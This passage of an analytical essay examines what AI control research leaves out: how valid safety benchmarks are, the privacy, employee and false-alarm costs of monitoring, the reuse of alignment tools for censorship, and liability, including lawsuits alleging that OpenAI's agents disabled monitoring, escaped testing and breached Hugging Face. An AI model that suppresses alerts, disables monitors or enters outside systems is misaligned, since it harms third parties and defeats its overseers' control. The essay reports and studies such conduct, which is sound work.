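Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe models that choose which American patients should get extra care. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predicted which patients would cost the most. Black patients often had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. A model could therefore predict costs very accurately and still be a bad measure of need.

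The online shop could make the same mistake. It might measure unapproved payments perfectly and learn little about whether the agent is safe for customers. Jacobs and Wallach suggest several ways to check a measure, including whether:

- it covers all the relevant parts of the construct
- it agrees with other measures that researchers have already validated
- it predicts other things that ought to depend on the construct
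- using it has acceptable consequences.

If "safe" includes privacy, the shop's safety score is incomplete because it doesn't measure privacy. To test the score's predictions, the shop could check whether systems with better scores had fewer incidents after launch. That wouldn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, so people evaluating such a risk have to rely much more on arguments about whether their test resembles the real danger.

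Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so no particular score qualifies a system as safe. A score supports calling a system safe when the tests cover the harms that readers will take "safe" to include, under conditions close to real use. People also disagree about which harms those are. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about how to measure fairness are really disputes about values, which people should discuss openly instead of settling them in the mathematics. Alignment research often lacks this discussion. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* examined 281 papers and found that they frequently did not define the population whose standards a model should meet.

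Benchmarks in general have similar problems. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

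Even the shop's simple score is uncertain. If the runs are independent, ten failures in 1,000 are consistent with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 1.8% (a 95% confidence interval). If two systems both score 99%, one could therefore fail more than three times as often as the other.

The usefulness score also has a validity problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that evaluations of AI agents don't support the productivity claims people use them to justify. The shop's agent might complete 90% of its tasks but save much less than 90% of the staff's time if employees have to check its replies or if the uncompleted tasks are the hardest ones.

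Averaging more tests together doesn't necessarily help. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, studied HELM Safety, a public ranking that combines five sets of tests into one score. In three of the four sets that seemed to test whether models refuse harmful requests, almost every model passed almost everything. They analysed the results of 81 models on the 398 requests in the fourth, HarmBench. A statistical model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text predicted these results better than one that treated refusing harmful requests as a single tendency. Its prediction error was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best one-dimensional version.

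Two models with equal HarmBench scores may refuse quite different requests. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank models by overall safety, which may be enough for some purposes. But the score can't show which model is less likely to help with a cyberattack.

### Safe for a given use in a given place

The word "safe" is vague, so safety engineers have long made people state the context when they claim a system is safe. A safety case, the structured argument that control researchers borrowed from these engineers, traditionally concludes that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes this definition from a British defence standard and argues that safety cases for the most advanced AI often depart from the practice behind it.

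In that practice, engineers first describe the system and its setting, then identify what could cause harm. They assess the probability and severity of harm from each hazard, and they keep updating the argument until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues say that AI safety cases concentrate too much on tests just before release. Aircraft safety comes from decisions engineers make throughout the design, as well as from testing.

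This criticism applies only to a limited extent to control, which assumes that the design may already have failed. But control also depends on design decisions about what the model can access, and a score from one configuration may not apply to another. If the shop later lets its agent change suppliers' bank details, the 990 successful runs no longer support a claim about the system the shop is using.

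Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI safety cases choose their harms. One influential paper counts only catastrophes, with damage in the billions of dollars or deaths in the thousands, so it leaves out psychological harm from flattery. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level, and "who decides?" They want regulators, users and developers to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable. British safety regulation requires companies to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A 1% failure rate alone doesn't determine whether the remaining risk is tolerable, because that rate might be acceptable for delayed refunds but far too high for stolen model weights.

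However, the example safety case in their own paper begins with the claim that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it examines only two hazards. They can't object to a claim just because it is narrow, provided that its limits are clear. The shop could meet their demand for context by reporting that a red team caused unapproved payments in 10 of 1,000 attempts, that the agent could read orders and issue refunds of up to £200, and that nobody tested for privacy breaches or wrong advice. Such a report would also avoid the framing trap.

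### Why keep the narrow score

Control researchers can reply that a narrow score is less misleading than a broad one. Other people can check a claim about ten unapproved payments in 1,000 attempts. An "overall safety" score of 87 out of 100 depends on weights that somebody chose, and good privacy results could offset a serious risk of theft in the total. To compare two safeguards, researchers also need to keep the forbidden outcome and the tasks the same.

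Measurement research supports much of this reply. Bean and colleagues advise researchers to measure only the intended phenomenon and to measure its parts separately. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) notes that safety concepts depend on values and context in a way that many tests of ability do not. Combining everything would therefore also make results harder to reproduce.

But the reply defends the score only if readers understand how narrow it is. If two systems each scored 99% for safety and 90% for usefulness, the shop's managers would reasonably think both systems were equally good for customers. Competition makes this worse because a supplier has more reason to improve the numbers buyers see than other numbers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks, including misaligned incentives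 and risks of gaming.

Evaluators can report other measurements alongside the safety and usefulness scores. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), for example, reports both how many tasks web agents complete and how many they complete without breaking a policy. Three open-source agents completed an average of 24.3% of tasks, and 15.0% without breaking a policy. The second figure fell from 18.2% when one policy applied to 7.1% when five or more did, which suggests that a test with few policies would overstate how well an agent would perform in a heavily regulated business.

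Confidence intervals and a list of excluded risks take very little work to add. Yu and colleagues put both in the lowest-effort grade of their checklist for benchmark designers. Only 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed specified which risks were not covered. The table applies the same kind of grading to the shop.

| Addition | What the shop's evaluators would need | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and groups of people the tests leave out | A written list | Low |
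| A confidence interval for each score | The counts they already have | Low |
| Results by language, type of task and red-team strategy | Labels on the existing runs | Low |
| Harmless actions that the safeguards stopped | Logs of the ordinary runs | Low |
| Completed tasks that broke a rule or exposed data | A review of the 900 completed tasks | Medium |
| Severity of each failure | A scale agreed before the test | Medium |
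| Harm to customers after launch | Incident reports and follow-up with customers | High |

A breakdown is informative only if each group has enough tasks. With 200 tasks in Portuguese, a completion rate of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the gap between languages is clear. With 20 tasks, the margin would be about 22 points, and evaluators would need more runs to compare languages with smaller gaps between them.

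## The costs of monitoring for users, employees and reviewers

Better measures of harm usually require a company to read more of what its customers and staff write, and to keep it longer. Shlegeris acknowledged this loss of privacy in Redwood Research's 2024 essay on rogue deployments. He wrote that strict privacy promises could shield an attacker who is refining a jailbreak, so it might be necessary to forbid such promises or to make AI companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

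A developer that monitors only its own agents intrudes on few outsiders, but the intrusion grows as safeguards extend to customers and the public. People who want threat models to cover more harms therefore have to weigh the harm the safeguards themselves would do, and a usefulness score leaves out most of that harm.

### Retained conversations and identity checks

Anthropic tried a version of the first remedy in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required all inputs to and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos class, to be stored for 30 days. The change mattered most to businesses with "zero data retention", meaning that the provider keeps none of their text. Anthropic now offered this only with its earlier models. Less than three months later, it dropped the requirement after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data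 Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Competition for such customers seems to limit how much privacy one developer can take away on its own, which is an argument for a legal rule if the retention is necessary.

Individual users have less bargaining power. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to delete a conversation from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. But if an automated system flags a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the chat's safety scores for up to seven. The flag alone is enough, so a false alarm could also lead to longer storage.

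Other people may obtain the data a company keeps. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) allows the company to give user data to a government that presents a valid legal demand, provided the demand is consistent with international human rights law. OpenAI may also disclose data if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. These limits are reasonable, but deletion gives more protection because nobody can demand or steal deleted conversations.

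Identity checks are the second remedy. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for a government photo ID and a live selfie before someone can use certain features, or as part of routine checks. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the images.

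Anthropic's identity check excludes people without a valid physical document, since it doesn't accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary papers. It also removes the anonymity of people who have good reason to want it, such as a dissident asking about a banned book. A determined attacker might still get around the check by using someone else's account.

### Closed accounts and reports to the police

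OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after the company detects a possible threat of violence. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. If they find a serious enough breach, OpenAI aims to revoke the user's access immediately. It may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

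Users can appeal, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company reverses its decision if the appeal succeeds. The company says only that it "may" tell users why it acted. Neither page states how many accounts OpenAI closes by mistake or how long an appeal takes. Someone who depends on the service for work could lose access during the appeal.

OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. It keeps the criteria flexible because a person planning violence may not mention the target, weapon and date. This should help staff recognise real threats that are vague, but it also makes it easier to mistake a novelist or an angry employee for an attacker.

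Many users were furious that OpenAI was scanning their conversations when the company first disclosed the practice in 2025, Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. In May 2026, AI Law Wiki, an unsigned and therefore weak source, reported that some OpenAI employees were alarmed that the company had failed to tell the police about users who described plans for violence. Both complaints could be justified, since a company can report some harmless people and still miss some dangerous ones.

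Fear of the police might also stop people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then it couldn't direct them to help. The anger Al-Sibai describes makes this plausible but doesn't show how many people changed what they typed.

These costs come mainly from safeguards against misuse, and developers would face many of them even without AI control. They count against control only to the extent that it uses the same methods on the same people.

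### Employees who work with monitored agents

Even a monitor that covers only a developer's own agents collects information about people. An agent's log contains an employee's instructions to the agent, the time of each one, and the mistakes the employee asked the agent to fix, so a manager could use the log to find out who works slowly.

Research on workplace monitoring suggests that monitoring employees would do modest harm. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 70 independent samples from 63 studies. The table gives its main results as correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

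| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress. The correlation was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratories, perhaps because students doing a brief task have no job to lose. But most of the workplace studies were not experiments, so the correlation there may arise because employers that offer stressful jobs also monitor more.

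The correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour matters if the threat model includes disloyal employees. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may retaliate. The correlation could also arise because employers start monitoring after staff have misbehaved. Either way, the average result gives no reason to expect monitoring to make staff more loyal.

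How employers use monitoring data may matter more than whether they collect it. Monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback, and −0.02 when it did not. Its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25 with performance targets and −0.08 without them. These are comparisons between different studies, some of them small, so they don't prove that feedback or targets caused the differences. They do suggest that keeping the agents' logs away from anyone who decides on pay or promotion would be an easy precaution.

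All this evidence comes from other kinds of work. Half the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and most of the workplace research was done in call centres, where managers already measure almost everything. AI researchers have more freedom to lose than call-centre workers, but also more influence over the rules. According to People Matters' *AI surveillance at work raising new mental health risks, warns ILO study*, a working paper from the International Labour Organisation warns that intrusive surveillance and opaque use of data threaten workers' wellbeing, and that some employees can't challenge or even understand algorithmic decisions about them.

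The choice of adversary affects how closely a developer watches its staff. In Redwood Research's essay, Shlegeris suggested that defences against rogue employees and outside hackers might mostly be enough to stop a scheming model too. A company that relied on those defences would have to treat its own staff as suspects. DeepMind assumes that all employees are trustworthy, so its approach doesn't require this.

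### Ten attacks in a million sessions

Real attacks are rare, which leads to both wrongful suspensions and overworked reviewers. Suppose a developer monitors a million sessions, ten of which contain an attack, and the monitor flags 95% of the attacks and 2% of the honest sessions. On average, it will flag 9.5 attacks and about 20,000 honest sessions, so only about one flag in 2,100 will be correct.

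In general, if *p* is the share of sessions with an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

When attacks are very rare, a monitor's false alarm rate matters far more than its detection rate. If a monitor checks a million honest sessions and 10 attacks, a 2% false alarm rate produces 20,000 false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch half an attack more on average and leave those false alarms unchanged. With detection still at 95%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 honest sessions for half the flags to be right.

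If the company suspended every flagged account automatically, it could punish up to 20,000 people to stop ten. Human review helps, but if reviewers wrongly upheld 1% of the false alarms, about 200 honest sessions would still end in a penalty. Under a retention rule like Anthropic's, the company could also keep all 20,000 honest conversations for two years, even if reviewers found nothing wrong with them.

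A second monitor would remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first, and the company sent reviewers only the sessions that both monitors flagged, reviewers would see about 409 sessions, including nine real attacks. The expected number of missed attacks would rise from 0.5 to about 1. This assumes that the monitors make mistakes independently, which two similar models probably wouldn't. Both might flag a security researcher who asks about malware, for example.

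### Reviewers and what they have to read

At three minutes each, 20,000 flags would take 1,000 hours to review. A reviewer who handled 160 a day would see a real attack about once every 13 working days, and could dismiss every flag without reading it and still be right 99.95% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge reviewers. A company could instead add known attacks to their queue and count how many they catch, much as a red team tests the automated monitor. This would also give reviewers more practice at recognising real attacks.

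Reviewers could work faster, but they would then be likely to miss attacks and uphold false alarms. Content moderators, who decide whether posts on social media break the rules, often have about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. At that speed, the 20,000 flags would take between 56 and 167 hours. But nobody can read a long conversation in 30 seconds, let alone check a user's history, so it would be hard to do the careful review OpenAI describes at that pace.

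Some of the material is also disturbing. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes moderators who report anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including intrusive memories, after viewing beheadings, animal cruelty and child abuse. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) presents the case of one moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder, which can't show how common the disorder is among moderators.

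The studies of moderators are more relevant to staff who read users' threats or accounts of abuse than to those who check an agent's code for sabotage. Code reviewers may get tired and bored, but they won't see images of beheadings. Even for staff who read disturbing material, text may affect people differently from pictures.

Red-teamers' work is closer to AI control. *When Testing AI Tests Us* explains that it can involve deliberately getting a model to produce distressing material, recording the output and starting again. At a hackers' convention in 2024, four red-teamers from Meta asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams!" Control red teams mostly look for theft and sabotage, so they would see less of this material unless control expanded to cover violence or abuse.

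### How people respond to being watched

Monitoring also changes what people do, which exposes it to the ripple effect trap that Selbst and colleagues named alongside the framing trap. One of the two common ripple effects they describe is "reinforcement politics", in which people use a new technology to strengthen the position they already hold. This typically happens when managers buy software to monitor their subordinates. An AI company might install a monitor to watch its agents and later use the logs in a dispute with staff who had raised safety concerns. This would give leaders who already have great power over the models more power over the people best placed to object.

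The other effect is "reactivity", in which people change their behaviour because somebody is measuring it. Selbst and colleagues give the example of people who learn to game their credit scores. Employees whose harmless work keeps setting off alarms might reword their requests, split them into smaller steps or move to a tool that nobody logs. False alarms would fall and the monitor would appear to have improved, but the company would know less about what its agents were doing. Honest employees would also be acting more like attackers, which would make a real attacker harder to spot.

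A control evaluation can miss how staff respond to a monitor, because its red team plays the hostile model while the staff behave as they did before the monitor was introduced. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies to learn how people respond to a technology before it is fully introduced. A developer could compare teams with and without the monitor for a few months and count how often each used unlogged tools.

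### A censor could use the same tools

Selbst and colleagues also warn that a new group can use a tool for the opposite of its original purpose. For example, a government might take software that courts adopted to release more defendants and use it to keep them in jail. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) similarly argue that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic", so a technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

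A developer can shape a model at three stages. Removing text from the training data has the deepest effect, but it requires enormous computing power and access to the whole training process. Training the finished model to prefer certain answers takes fewer resources, but users can sometimes get around it. The last stage, when the model is already in use, is the easiest to change. The developer can alter the model's hidden instructions or add classifiers, which are programs that screen its inputs and outputs. The monitors used in AI control belong mostly to this stage.

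Ball and Hackemann give examples of censors already using all three methods. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann think an output filter was probably responsible. They also argue that private owners can misuse these methods, and cite Elon Musk's changes to his company's model, Grok, to suit his political views.

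A more accurate classifier would raise fewer false alarms about honest users, but Ball and Hackemann point out that greater accuracy also makes censorship more effective. A crude filter that blocks a dissident's essay may also block a party official's speech, which gives the censor a reason to loosen the filter, while a precise filter would block only the essay.

Their evidence shows that governments and companies use these methods for censorship, but not how much safety research has helped them do so. They acknowledge that a government can simply ban a foreign model. They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can help criminals and endanger vulnerable users. They recommend giving independent auditors access to training methods and data, building external tests that detect suppressed information, and keeping enough rival models available that users can switch.

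Their case applies to control, except that the monitor itself would be harder to reuse for censorship than the infrastructure around it. A monitor trained to detect an agent's attempts to copy its weights would need a new set of examples to recognise political dissent. But a company that already reads every conversation, stores the suspicious ones and knows each user's legal name has most of the infrastructure that censorship requires.

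### How far the costs can fall

Defenders of control can reply that much of its monitoring covers the developer's own agents, which have no privacy to lose. Real attacks are also much more common in tests than in the example of a million sessions. Anthropic found six breaches in 141,006 evaluation runs. A monitor with the example's detection and false alarm rates would have flagged about 2,800 of those runs, five or six of them correctly. In UK AISI's 122 runs, ten of which contained unsanctioned actions, it would have flagged about 12, nine or ten of them correctly.

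This answers most of the objections about users and the police, as long as control stays inside the company. It does little for employees, because their instructions are in the logs. There is also a case for extending control to clinics and other deployers, but this answer would not work there. For example, the logs of a clinic's agents would contain patients' messages.

With automated review, strangers read fewer conversations and reviewers see less disturbing material, but people still have to make the hardest decisions. OpenAI keeps human reviewers partly because automated systems may detect a warning sign without fully understanding the person's intent. A system that is correct in one of every 2,100 flags is also poorly suited to deciding whether to report someone to the police.

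Automation also makes it cheaper to watch everybody. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that automated censorship of messages had relied mostly on matching keywords, which people could evade with a little ingenuity. A language model can follow the meaning of a conversation, which spares reviewers from reading too much but also removes a practical limit on surveillance.

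A developer can also monitor without keeping the text. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which, according to CX Today, checks customers' use of its most advanced models without retaining prompts or answers. This would largely remove the risk that someone steals the conversations or demands them later. It would not prevent false alarms, because the system still has to assess each session.

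Deleting the text makes some threats harder to find. OpenAI says that certain risks become clear only across several conversations, and Shlegeris worried about an attacker who spreads his attempts over many sessions. Anthropic discovered its breaches by rereading saved runs that were up to three months old. A company could keep a running risk score for each account instead of the text, but a user would struggle to challenge a score without the conversations behind it.

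A developer has little reason to quickly delete the records of its own test runs. It could delete customers' unflagged conversations at once and keep flagged ones only until a reviewer had dismissed them or the user had had time to appeal. However, it could not then search old conversations for an attack that its monitor had missed.

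## Whether anyone else is responsible for the excluded harms

Safeguards have downsides, so control researchers have a reason to focus on their own problem and leave other harms to other people. Shah and colleagues defend DeepMind's scope partly for this reason. The defence works only if someone else studies the excluded harms and someone with power over developers makes them act on the findings.

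### How separately safety and ethics researchers work

Researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as bias and accountability in existing systems, are the obvious people to study the excluded harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms (including "AI control") or 102 ethics terms and that a language model then classified as relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

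Roytburg and Miller called a paper "pure" if all its keywords came from one list and "mixed" if they came from both. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They classified authors the same way and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These figures are consistent only if the count leaves out mixed authors. The two lower figures imply that for every collaboration across the divide, there were about 2.8 between safety authors and 2.1 between ethics authors, so 4.9 of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83%, were within one field. The main result therefore leaves out the 2,328 mixed authors, who were 51% of the 4,564 authors on the map.

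The specialists collaborate within their own field more often than chance would predict, since random pairing would put only about half of their collaborations within one field. The division among the other authors is less clear, because a single stray keyword is enough to class an author as mixed, so that group may include many people who do little work across the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from a few prolific authors who connect everyone. Another test shows the divide more clearly, with 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% expected by chance.

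The study excludes preprints and essays, where much of control's threat model appears. It also can't show whether researchers read work from the other field, or which harms either field neglects. Two fields that rarely collaborate could still cover everything together. The separation matters most for problems that need knowledge from both fields, such as an agent that leaks patients' records.

Even thorough research doesn't give anyone the power to change how a developer tests its models. Courts have that power.

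### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, through the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. No court has ruled on the allegations, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes.

California makes two claims against OpenAI. Under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The state also claims public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. On this claim, according to International Business Times UK, it argues that unsafe tests could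 harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

Both claims concern OpenAI's choices more than its models' aims. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models during experiments, assured the public that it constantly oversaw those experiments, and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The California Attorney General's office says in its announcement of the lawsuit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Critics of what AI control leaves out make much the same complaint.

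According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta also cited OpenAI's own report that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Greenblatt ranks tricks that blind the monitor in his most urgent cluster, so the state's case about harm to the public now includes a failure of control in his sense.

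California alleges that OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The office also called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The two descriptions differ, because an agent can leave its test environment without attacking anybody. The number of incidents is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many of them had victims.

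California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money or property it gained through them, give up the profits and pay civil penalties. Each defendant would pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each misled customer instead, a million customers would make the total $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

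OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs' incidents suggest that a ruling against OpenAI would affect the whole industry, but they don't show that OpenAI was careful.

### A hacking lawsuit that the victim did not bring

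Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer crime law, alleging that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems. LASST tries to rule out the defense that the agents acted by themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A California law in force since January bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

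That law removes one defence, but LASST still has to prove its case. It may struggle to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, because the company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

LASST must also show that it has a right to sue. The group says no AI has hacked it, as far as it knows. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided "somebody" had to act after Hugging Face indicated it would not. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and other resources it spent dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". If the court rejects LASST's standing, public officials or victims will have to bring similar cases, and victims may have business reasons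 to stay on good terms with a developer.

In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic tells potential investors that the law is unsettled and that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" when an agent causes harm. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists the open questions, including whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when they legally bind the person who deployed it. The warning shows that Anthropic already treats harm by its agents as a possible cost to itself, though it is not a prediction that the company will lose such cases, since a prospectus is meant to disclose risks.

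### How liability could move the boundary

Suppose a safeguard costs *c* a year and reduces the yearly chance of a break-in by *d*. A break-in costs the developer *A* and outsiders *B*, and the developer expects to pay a share *k* of the outsiders' loss. If it considers only its own money, it will buy the safeguard when

*c* < *d*(*A* + *kB*)

For example, a monitor might cost $200,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%, where a break-in would cost the developer $1 million and outsiders $10 million. With no liability, the monitor saves the developer an average of $40,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying. With full liability, it saves $440,000 a year. The developer breaks even when *k*, the share of outsiders' losses it must pay, is 40%.

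At that point, "an agent enters an outside system" would belong on the company's list of forbidden outcomes for financial reasons alone, even if nobody there changed their mind about existential risk or accepted the argument about the framing trap. Kind expects liability to have the same effect on deployers.

But *k* depends on whether victims discover the harm, trace it to the developer and win in court. If half of them discover it and half of those recover their full loss, *k* is 25%, and the developer in the example still won't buy the monitor. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed. A duty to notify victims would raise *k* even if compensation rules stayed the same.

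The legal theory matters too. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Neely (2026) observes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that these cases rest on what the company told consumers about safety. A developer can reduce its exposure to such a claim by promising less. Promising less would be an improvement if the company had called a narrowly tested model "safe", but it wouldn't protect anyone from the model. A nuisance claim is harder to escape this way because it concerns the danger itself.

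Liability could also discourage companies from looking for harm. California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures for its complaint, and other developers may conclude that they should keep fewer records or publish less. Courts could weaken this incentive by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency. Liability is a poor deterrent for the largest disasters, which is part of why control's focus on catastrophe is valuable. A company can't pay out more than it has, so a developer facing a small chance of causing damage far beyond its total value would still have too little financial reason to prevent it.

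### What outside researchers may examine

Outside researchers could find harms before anyone sues. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot that gives Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to its internal systems. According to a secondhand account in Inc. Russia, a business news site, the access includes experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage, such as attempts to hide bad behaviour or get around safeguards. The others will study training and how well existing checks work.

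As reported, this remit does not include harm to outsiders as a separate subject. Researchers who inspect the monitoring might still notice that nobody checks whether agents contact outside systems, and fixing that would protect third parties. They would be less likely to notice a chatbot that flatters its users or a product that reads messages from people who never installed it. Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

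Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the outside reviewer more freedom to publish. According to Neely, METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified. This makes the findings more credible, but it doesn't by itself extend the threat model to cover more victims.

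### Which harms have an owner

A harm has a clear owner if somebody can prevent it and has a strong reason to, such as a law or a likely lawsuit. Developers that practise control are the clear owners of the three harms at the top of Redwood's ranking: rogue internal copies, sabotaged safety research and stolen weights. The table covers the other six harms from the opening comparison.

| Harm | Who could prevent it | Who could make them act | Is there a clear owner? |
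|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of an outside organisation | The developer that runs the agents | Victims and state attorneys general | Probably the developer, if courts accept the claims |
| Fraud or a cyberattack with the model's help | The developer's misuse staff and the target's own security staff | Police, regulators and victims | Yes, though several parties share it |
| Bad advice or deleted files through honest error | The developer and the deployer | Users and state attorneys general | Yes for serious harm, but the split between developer and deployer is unsettled |
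| Manipulation of staff or the public | Mainly the developer | Very few people, since victims may not know | Only in part |
| Unmonitored use of the model by an employee | The developer's security staff | The developer's leaders | Yes, unless the leaders are responsible |
| Gradual loss of work, skills or trust | Many companies and governments together | Nobody in particular | No |

Control's narrow scope is therefore easiest to defend for customer misuse and for serious errors that hurt users. Developers have staff who work on misuse, and injured users have begun to sue. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports more than 30 lawsuits over a single mass shooting in British Columbia, in which the plaintiffs say ChatGPT's actions harmed them. Those lawsuits may fail, but people are at least trying to hold the developer responsible.

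The scope leaves out manipulation that involves no scheming model and that no person intends. Users may like a product that misleads them, so complaints and lawsuits would come late or never. Misuse by a developer's own leaders has a similar problem, because the people who could order an investigation would be its targets. Auditors who report to a government could investigate instead, but OpenAI's pilot, as reported, covers its models and its checks on them.

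Nobody is responsible for the gradual loss of work, skills or trust. A worker whose skills have faded can't show which company's model caused this, and each company can truthfully say that its contribution was small. Governments are the natural candidates to take responsibility, since they already run schools and set labour policy, but they would need figures on how people use AI that only the developers have.
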